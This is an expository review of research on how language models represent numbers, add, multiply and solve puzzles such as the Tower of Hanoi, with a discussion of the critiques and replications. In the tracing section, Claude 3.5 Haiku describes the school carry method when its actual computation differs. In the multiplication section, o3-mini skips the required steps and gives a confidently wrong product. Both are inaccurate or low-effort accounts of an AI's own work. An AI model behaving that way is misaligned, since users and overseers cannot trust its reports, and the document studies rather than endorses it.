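Large models seem to represent numbers in a related way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activations for different numbers lie along a helix, shaped like a spiral staircase. The height rises steadily with the number, while the position around the staircase repeats. The full shape has more than three dimensions because it repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network also uses the first three of these periods.

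*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises the evidence that models use this helix. The helix plays a causal role in addition, where a model builds the helix for *a* + *b* from those for *a* and *b*. The paper also describes 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues, in which the attention layers dealt mainly with remainders and the neurons with the approximate size of the answer.

A helix is evidence that a model has learned something about quantity from text. Numbers that are close in size or share a last digit have related activations, which the model could use to calculate. But a model that represents numbers well may still use a poor procedure to add them.

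### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models do arithmetic without special training in it. One is GPT-J, whose accuracy Razeghi and colleagues had linked to how often numbers appeared in its training text. The paper describes Llama 3 8B in most detail. That model has a single token for every number up to 1,000, so it answers a short sum in one forward pass.

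To find which parts of the network matter for arithmetic, researchers gave a language model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activations with those it had for "21 + 17 =". If the component mattered, the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the second half of the network build the answer. These components account for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total, are enough.

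Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to one of the numbers being in a certain range, or to features such as both numbers being odd. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 165, and a third favours answers ending in 8, only 158 satisfies all three.

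Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule, though they counted any overlap above 60% as a match. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They found such rules from early in training and, unlike in the modular addition network, no sign that the rules had replaced another method.

Llama's training text could well contain most of the roughly half a million additions with a result of at most 1,000, so correct answers alone would not rule out memory. The behaviour of its neurons is better evidence. A neuron that responds to every subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 covers thousands of problems and should respond to a new one in the same way. This rule depends on the size of the numbers rather than their wording, and it is not a fragment of text. The recombination claim is therefore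 wrong about these sums if it means that models put together remembered pieces. The critics have a stronger case when they expect the skill to be limited, since rules about particular ranges may not work outside them.

The line between heuristics and an algorithm is also less clear than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In the rotation method, each circle alone is a poor guide to the answer, but all five together give an exact result. A commenter on the Othello report made a similar point about fast electronic adders, which do so many simple operations at once that someone who examined the parts one by one would see no algorithm. The important question is whether the rules together follow a general pattern, which Nikankin and colleagues' list of rule types does not show.

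### Tracing 36 + 59

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces particular answers. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of units that are easier to interpret, and mapped how these units influence one another. One of their examples was 36 + 59, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

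Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by adding roughly 36 to roughly 60, which gives a value near 92. The other uses only the last digits: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be off by several units without changing the result, and the model never has to carry a 1 as a separate step.

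The path for the last digit contains a stored fact, that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, but school addition also relies on stored facts. The rough path has no counterpart in the written method children learn, and the model probably did not copy this combination of paths from explanations in its training text.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the textbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace showed a different method. The recombination claim accounts rather well for the explanation, which matches what people usually write about sums and has little to do with how the model got its answer, but it accounts badly for the calculation itself. A model's own description is therefore not a reliable guide to how it calculates, at least when it answers without written steps.

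### A carry that is estimated and rounded down

In longer sums, a model that writes the leading digit first has to compute each carry in advance. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that uses one token per digit. The model got about 28% of the sums in a test set entirely right, so there were many errors to examine.

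They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The exact value of this quantity at position *p*, which they call the carry potential, is

Φₚ = Σⱼ rₚ₊ⱼ / 10ʲ

where rₚ₊ⱼ is the sum of the digits in the column *j* places to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the model should write 6.

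If the model's estimate is Φ plus some normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error | Φ) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance that the carry comes out too low, and the second is the chance that it comes out too high. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. With that value, an error is practically impossible at Φ = 1.51, but its chance is about 34% at Φ = 1.98. "Noise" here means imprecision in the network's estimate rather than random sampling, since the model always chose its most probable token.

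The errors largely followed this pattern. They clustered where Φ was close to a whole number, and the formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. Of 705 wrong digits sampled, 93% were off by one. The estimates became less precise when the model had more numbers to add, with σ rising to 0.12 for four numbers and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even sums with Φ halfway between two whole numbers, where errors are least likely, have an error rate of nearly 5%.

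A shortcut that ignores distant columns would also fail mostly near whole numbers, where those columns decide the carry. But the simplest such shortcut, which looks only one column back, can miss carries but not add extra ones, and Qwen3-4B made both kinds of error. Steering provides further evidence for a continuous estimate. When Wen and colleagues pushed the activations from values typical of a carry of 1 towards values typical of a carry of 2, the model's answer changed from 4 to 5. In the examples they report, wrong answers close to the boundary needed a smaller push than right answers far from it.

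Probes could read the column sum, without its carry, from the activations with 98.6% accuracy. Wen and colleagues got 96.0% of digits right when they combined that reading with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined the true column sum with the carry read from the activations. The model thus adds the digits within a column quite reliably, and its main weakness is the carry.

The school method doesn't involve estimating carries, so Qwen3-4B is not following it. The model probably isn't piecing together remembered sums either, because the carry potential depends on the digits of all three numbers, and no text could contain that many combinations. Wen and colleagues found similar errors in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, but they haven't traced the full mechanism, and the first and last digits of an answer behave differently from the rest.

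### Wrong digits with the right parity

In October 2026 Bolton and colleagues tested whether the same account explains errors in multiplication and found that it did not. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, from single digits up to three digits by four, and had them answer directly. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the noisy carry formula fitted the errors worse than a constant error rate. Carry potentials are much larger and more variable in multiplication, where the columns hold sums of products.

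The errors in the tens column followed a different pattern. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong digits there, and 92.7% of them matched the correct digit in being odd or even. Wrong digits chosen at random would match only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
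| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. Llama uses one token for up to three digits, but separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma may have been too inaccurate to show it. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one but showed a much weaker effect. In the two highest columns of Qwen3.5-2B's answers, most errors were off by one instead, as in addition.

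Bolton and colleagues think the model may track whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it tracks the exact digit. That would fit a representation like the helix, in which a wave with period two could stay clear while the others became blurred. It would also mean that many of the model's wrong answers contain a correct partial calculation, which can't be seen when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

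But a smaller table of patterns could produce the same result. Whether the tens digit of a product is odd or even depends only on the last digit of each factor and on whether each factor's tens digit is odd or even. For example, 13 × 17 = 221 and 33 × 57 = 1,881 both have an even tens digit. There are only 400 such combinations, while finding the exact tens digit requires 10,000, so a model could learn the parity from far fewer examples. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers. They propose looking for parity in the activations next, and changing it to see whether the answers change accordingly.

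## Long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi with written-out reasoning

The small models in the carry and parity experiments had to answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out its working, so if it has learned long multiplication as a general procedure, it should be able to multiply numbers of any length, as long as the working fits in its output.

In the autumn of 2024, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested OpenAI's models on long multiplication, using every combination of number lengths up to 20 digits. He told the University of Waterloo that October that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, already struggled with four-digit numbers, while the reasoning model o1 struggled only beyond nine digits. In early 2025 he repeated the test with a newer reasoning model, o3-mini, which became unreliable beyond 13 digits.

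The work in long multiplication grows with the square of the numbers' length, so the gaps between these limits are larger than they look. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, two nine-digit numbers 81, and two 13-digit numbers 169. So o1 could do about five times as much work as GPT-4o before it started to fail, and o3-mini about twice as much as o1.

Deng saw the limit as a sign that the models struggle to generalise. He said a model trained on products of up to nine digits typically can't multiply ten-digit numbers. That was true of the GPT-3 model Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned, but nobody outside OpenAI knows which lengths o1 was trained on. Its limit could equally come from small errors that add up over a longer calculation.

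The results count more against a stronger version of the recombination claim, which says that models look up their answers. There are far too many possible nine-digit products for o1 to have looked up the ones it gave. Boykis (2024), in *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?*, describes a model's answer to "2 + 2" as this kind of lookup, in an enormous table of human knowledge and based on how often the model has seen that text.

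### Did the model do the work?

Boykis quotes the prompt from one experiment on GPT-4o. It includes instructions to calculate the product of two numbers and give the final answer in a fixed format, but none on how to do the calculation. When the answer is wrong, the model may have estimated the product instead of working it out.

In online discussions in early 2025, critics cited the 13-digit limit as proof that the models don't understand multiplication. One argued that a system has no idea what a multiplication algorithm is if it has taken in all of human literature and still can't multiply past 13 digits.

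Another participant then asked o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, to explain a basic multiplication method and then use it to multiply two 13-digit numbers. The model replied that all the shifts and multiplications would take a long time, skipped them and gave a wrong product. When the participant told it to follow the method anyway, it did and got the correct product. The participant concluded that the model knew the algorithm but had not bothered to use it.

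This was one person's trial with one pair of numbers. Thirteen digits is also about where o3-mini's accuracy was starting to fall, so it might have got the product right on a second attempt without the extra instruction. Someone else had asked o1 to multiply by the school method with every carry written out, and found that it usually managed five digits but not six, which is much worse than its results in Deng's grid. They also tried only a few examples, and thought that prescribing the method had made the task harder. Telling a model to show every step therefore doesn't reliably help.

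Still, the explanation is plausible. Others reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also wrote that calculating by hand would take too long, and looked for a hidden pattern in the numbers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems may well encourage this, because competition problems usually have a clever solution. The user who had tested o3-mini admitted that its behaviour was a defect either way. If the model mistook its estimate for the exact product, it overestimated its ability.

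### Seven products in 2026

The models of 2026 do better, at least with numbers of up to nine digits. sanand0 asked 67 models to work out seven products, five times each, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the first round, in May 2025, no model got credit for the last product. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got only 10.

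The page with the first round's results, *are llms any good at mental math*, includes a typical failure. To multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234, a model sensibly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766. It then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 12,234 (it should have been 1,234), detected an error, and "re-evaluated" the product directly as 10,989,343,694,778. The correct answer is 10,989,169,755,678, so only the first five digits and the last two are right. This pattern, which Dziri and colleagues had also found in 2023, suggests that the model switched from calculating to estimating.

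The comparison between the two rounds exaggerates the progress on the hardest problem. The 2025 answer key was wrong because the JavaScript code that produced it rounded the 18-digit product, so an exact answer could have been counted as an error. sanand0 corrected the key for 2026 but did not retest the older models.

The perfect scores are also less informative than they look. The seven problems never changed, their digits mostly run in order, and the product of 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 is a well-known curiosity whose answer is probably on many web pages. A perfect score also takes only five correct answers, and a model that gets such a product right only 55% of the time would get five out of five in about one test in 20. Finally, o1 was still doing well at nine digits in 2024, so the test does not show whether newer models can multiply numbers longer than 13 digits.

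### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked the same question about puzzles. They chose four that they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules, and whose solutions a program could check move by move.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution | Where accuracy had collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
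| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack | roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the Tower of Hanoi, the disks have different sizes and start on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never put it on a smaller one.

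The team compared reasoning models with versions that don't write a long chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. They also tested o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no tools. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

### Why each disk doubles the work

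With three disks, the largest can't move until the other two are on the spare peg, which takes three moves. The fourth move takes the largest disk to its destination, and three more put the other two on top of it, for a total of seven.

The same reasoning works for any number. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

because the solver has to move the smaller disks twice and the largest once. With M(1) = 1, this gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, or M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The last column of the table below uses an estimate of 10 tokens per move by Lawsen, one of the paper's critics.

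| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Although the solutions are long, each move is easy to find. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. A solver who knows this rule only has to remember where the disks are.

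### The collapse

Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, both kinds failed every time. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly all the puzzles with five disks and almost none with eight.

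Claude's written reasoning changed with difficulty too. On easy puzzles it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles the correct solution usually came late, after several wrong ones. On puzzles beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed, it never found a correct solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Most surprisingly, they began to write less as they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most still had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

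Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, saw the same thing when he had Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiply numbers of increasing length. Accuracy dropped sharply at a certain number of digits, and raising the limit on thinking tokens moved the drop to longer numbers without changing its shape much. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Claude's usage peaked at about 3,000 and then fell as the numbers got longer. Claude did better with a limit of 8,192 even though it still used fewer than 4,096, so the limit seems to affect more than when the model has to stop.

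Dalton concludes that reasoning models rely on heuristics that break down on long problems, and that the models "give up" on hard ones. One would also expect these token counts if the models skipped steps, as o3-mini did with the 13-digit product. The counts don't show whether a model is unable to carry out a long procedure or its training discourages it from trying.

In one test, the Apple team put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without the algorithm. The team found this striking because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one.

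But the models had very probably learned the algorithm already, since it appears in many programming courses, and if so, supplying it again wouldn't help. The team answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. However, the pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle was a procedure for trying every possible move and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution. The Checker Jumping result therefore doesn't settle whether models can follow an explicit procedure. The Tower of Hanoi result is better evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding it.

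### Output limits and shortened answers

Critics of language models took the paper as proof that reasoning models are "mere stochastic parrots", according to a later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025). Others attacked the experiments. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

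Lawsen's first objection was that the models reached their 64,000-token limit. An early version assumed that a model has to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up the limit at about seven disks, close to where the models failed. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers pointed out that the models don't do this. If a model writes the list once, the solution for 12 disks still fits within the limit. At eight disks, there is room for about 25 complete lists.

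Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that the models stopped early to keep their answers short. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model's output included the sentence "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". On this view, the grading program counted a sensibly shortened answer as a failure of reasoning.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a good answer, because cutting a list short leaves it incomplete but doesn't introduce a wrong move. Shortened answers may still explain some failures on the largest puzzles.

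The models may also have had a correct method and made occasional errors in carrying it out. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant chance of error per move would roughly square the success rate. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate would predict about 3% with nine disks, or an average of less than one success in 25 attempts, and R1's accuracy did collapse at nine. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's method changed or that it never had one.

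The Apple team tried to rule out part of this explanation by making R1 always choose its most probable token. R1 then failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than before, so random choice was not the cause. Errors could still arise inside the network, like the accumulating noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, or why it went wrong at about the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs.

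### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, but Apple tested the models on six or more pairs and marked them down for failing to solve it.

The revised paper leaves these cases out. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. They suggest that the models' training data from the web contained few larger versions of River Crossing, which would explain why the models failed at a puzzle needing 11 moves but managed about 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi. If so, performance depended more on familiarity with a puzzle than on its difficulty, much as defenders of the recombination claim would expect.

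Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, at the Spanish National Research Council, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution and running each version ten times. Gemini had little trouble with two-person boats, which can take at most three pairs across, so not all reasoning models of 2025 had the early failure Apple reported. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It did worst with a three-person boat and four or five pairs.

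The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-person boat makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their agent throughout, and this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model only has to find this pattern and keep count of the pairs. But with five pairs and a three-person boat, very few sequences of moves work, and the model has to search for one.

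Still, the result is strong evidence that reasoning models can produce long exact answers. Gemini could evidently write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the moves followed a simple pattern. The training text probably didn't contain a solution for 100 pairs, though it may have contained the pattern.

Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, as Lawsen and the Apple team both recognise. A more recent analysis, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), combines solution length with how local the effects of a move are and how many moves are available. In Blocks World, for example, solution length grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, but the solver has many more moves to choose from than in the Tower of Hanoi.

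Lawsen raised another problem with Blocks World. The original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any solution at all, although the grading program accepted longer ones too. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says the budget did not allow enough trials for a proper statistical test.

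This shows that the models could state the general rule, which their failed lists of moves did not show. A programmer who knows the rule might also make a mistake when writing out 255 moves by hand.

But the experiment provides little evidence for or against the recombination claim. The program is a few lines long and a standard textbook example, so a model that only reproduced its training text would write it correctly. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools, since programs for all four puzzles are likely to be in the training text. They compare their test to an exam in which students must solve integrals by hand although software could do it instantly.

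They also cite the Chinese room to argue that a system can use a tool without understanding the problem. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. But Searle's argument applies just as well to a system that solves every puzzle without tools, so it bears on the claim about meaning rather than the claim about recombination.

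Success on the Tower of Hanoi is weaker evidence of recombination than success in multiplication, because the model may be remembering the answer rather than following a general procedure. Experimenters can keep inventing new nine-digit multiplications, but each number of disks has only one shortest solution from the standard starting position, and the full list of moves for eight disks may well be on the web. The Apple team chose puzzles partly to avoid such contamination, but for this puzzle they probably didn't succeed.

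### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection about output length by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, with less output at each stage. Each prompt described the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the position those moves had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten.

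Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. As the number of disks increased, the amount of reasoning per request rose and then fell, as in Apple's experiment, even though each answer was now short. This supports part of Apple's finding, since neither the token limit nor a tendency to avoid writing long lists can explain these failures. Occasional slips could still explain them, because the model had to make at least 255 moves with eight disks, and one illegal move ended the attempt.

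A follow-up study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), used only the Tower of Hanoi, for similar reasons. The puzzle can be solved for any number of disks, and the study used at most eight and allowed 30,000 tokens, far more than the list of moves requires.

In a second experiment, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, each adding a few moves to the other's. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle with only four disks, which take 15 moves. In most attempts they made no illegal moves, but they moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal. They probably failed because neither copy kept to a single plan from one turn to the next. Accumulated slips can't explain these failures, because every move was legal, and neither can ignorance of the puzzle, because the same model did better with four disks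 when it worked alone.

The puzzle experiments all used models from 2025, and the problem size at which models fail has changed quickly. GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication in 2024, and within months o3-mini could handle three times as many digits. A collapse at eight disks in Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore doesn't show where the models of late 2026 fail, and finding that out would take a new test.

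## Sums of up to 100 digits and how errors build up

Addition is a better task than multiplication for watching errors build up, because each extra digit adds only one column of work. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 10,000 sums each, 100 for every length from 1 to 100 digits. The two numbers in a sum had the same length and were otherwise random. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." This discourages a model from showing its steps, but the group tried several other prompts and none worked significantly better. An answer counted as right if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it, even next to a wrong one.

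The models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. All of them became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Across all models and lengths, at least a quarter of the answers were wrong. The decline was uneven, and a model sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

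Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the test when it was allowed to run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python program. It still made some errors, either by not running a program or by copying the program's output incorrectly.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For example, the correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the second number one place to the right gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the result of a shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 tries.

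The other kind is a close carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts with 3. The group checked only the first wrong digit from the left. To count as a close carry error, that digit had to be off by one in the direction a wrong carry would cause, and the next column to the right had to add to 9 or 10. About a fifth of columns have such a sum, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits, so wrong digits placed at random would meet both conditions about 2% of the time.

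| Model | Errors of the two kinds | Digits per token | Usual shift of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place right |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places right |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places right |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | left or right |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place right |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place right |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also gave answers at least 1.5 times as long as the correct one, sometimes thousands of digits long.

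Close carries are a clue to how the models add. Someone who works from right to left is no more likely to make a mistake on a column that adds up to 9 than on one that adds up to 4. But when a system writes the leading digit first, carries are hardest to judge in columns that add up to 9 or 10. Those sums are also where an estimated carry of the kind Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B would be nearest to its rounding point.

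Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. It would then get a sum with *n* close carries right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits, and counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The counts often followed the predicted distribution closely, especially for Gemma. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

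This is only weak evidence of random slips, because the digits were random too. The shortcut described earlier, which works out a carry from only one column, fails whenever that column adds up to 9 and receives a carry. Such columns occur at random in random numbers, so the errors from this fixed rule would also look much like random slips. The models sometimes added a carry that wasn't there, which this shortcut never does, so they can't have been using exactly this rule. Ruling out a better shortcut of the same type would require repeated attempts at the same sums.

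### Why multiples of three are easier for GPT-5

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 123456789 becomes 123, 456 and 789, but 1234567890 becomes 123, 456, 789 and 0.

In the nine-digit case, every token carries at 1,000. In the ten-digit case, the last token carries at 10 and the others at 1,000, and the place values of the earlier tokens depend on the length of the last one. A model that treated the last token like the rest would misplace the digits. This mechanism is a plausible guess, but the link between misalignment errors and tokens is well supported. These errors rose and fell with a period of three digits in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all appear to group digits in threes. Bie and colleagues found no such pattern in the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to use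 one token per digit.

However, the models that used single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. They have to locate the right position in a row of 80 separate digits instead of 27 groups, which may be harder.

The dependence on tokens is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models had learned addition as a general rule, since the rule doesn't depend on how software splits up the digits. It doesn't fit much better with the idea that they recombine training text. A misaligned answer matches, at least in its first six digits, the correct sum of two wrongly placed numbers, and the training text can't have contained that sum either.

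### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of these models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested some of their successors on 44 kinds of number task, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting between formats, at both familiar and longer lengths. On the longer inputs, GPT-5.4 got 40.2% exactly right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 50.0%. Gemini 3 got 63.4% with minimal thinking and 85.0% with its high setting, which used 21 times as many tokens per request.

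The two Gemini scores come from the same model, so much of its failure on long inputs happened because it didn't write out its working. On inputs of familiar length, though, Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4% with the high thinking setting.

The most recent comparison, from the end of October 2026, is *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), which tested ten language models on sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of 2- to 20-digit numbers. Each model was given 220 problems, 20 at each length, and could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right, including those of 20-digit numbers, whereas o3-mini's limit in early 2025 was 13 digits. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

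Five models with openly available parameters got between 149 and 199 right. Most of their failures came from reaching the token limit, which is weak evidence about whether they can add. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, finished its three wrong answers well within the limit, and they looked just like its correct ones.

Those three errors came from 40 sums with 26,000 columns in total. If each wrong sum contained a single mistake, GPT-6.1 Sol went wrong about once in 8,700 columns. At that rate it would fail on about 1% of 100-digit sums. Twenty problems per length are too few to confirm this, since a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get 20 out of 20 about one time in 20. But the steep decline in accuracy that Bie and colleagues measured below 100 digits now clearly occurs at much longer numbers. They wrote that models would need new designs, data sources and training strategies to add reliably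 without tools. It's unclear how much the companies changed any of these, but the improvement came within a year.

### A formula for accumulated error

Raju and Netrapalli try to derive the shape of the decline from the way transformers work. To write one digit of a sum, a model needs only two digits and a carry. Its attention mechanism also gives a little weight to tokens that don't matter, and in a long problem there are many of them. Their formula for the share of answers that are entirely right is

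a(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where *c* is the size of the task, such as the number of digits. The function γ(s, x) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. Raju and Netrapalli choose the other two numbers, *r* and *q*, to fit each model's results on each task.

The derivation begins with an imaginary network that always solves the task and assumes that the real model behaves like a copy of it with slightly wrong parameters. Just before choosing a token, each network computes a vector, a list of numbers that determines the choice. The error is the difference between the two vectors. The model chooses a wrong token if the length of the error exceeds a threshold τ, so the whole answer is right if the largest error along the way stays below τ.

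They then assume that the largest error can point in *q* independent directions, roughly one for each wrong token that might plausibly compete with the right one. Its components E₁ to E_q follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance *v*. The chance that the error stays below the threshold is

P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²) = γ(q/2, τ²/(2v)) / Γ(q/2)

which is the standard result for a sum of squared normal variables.

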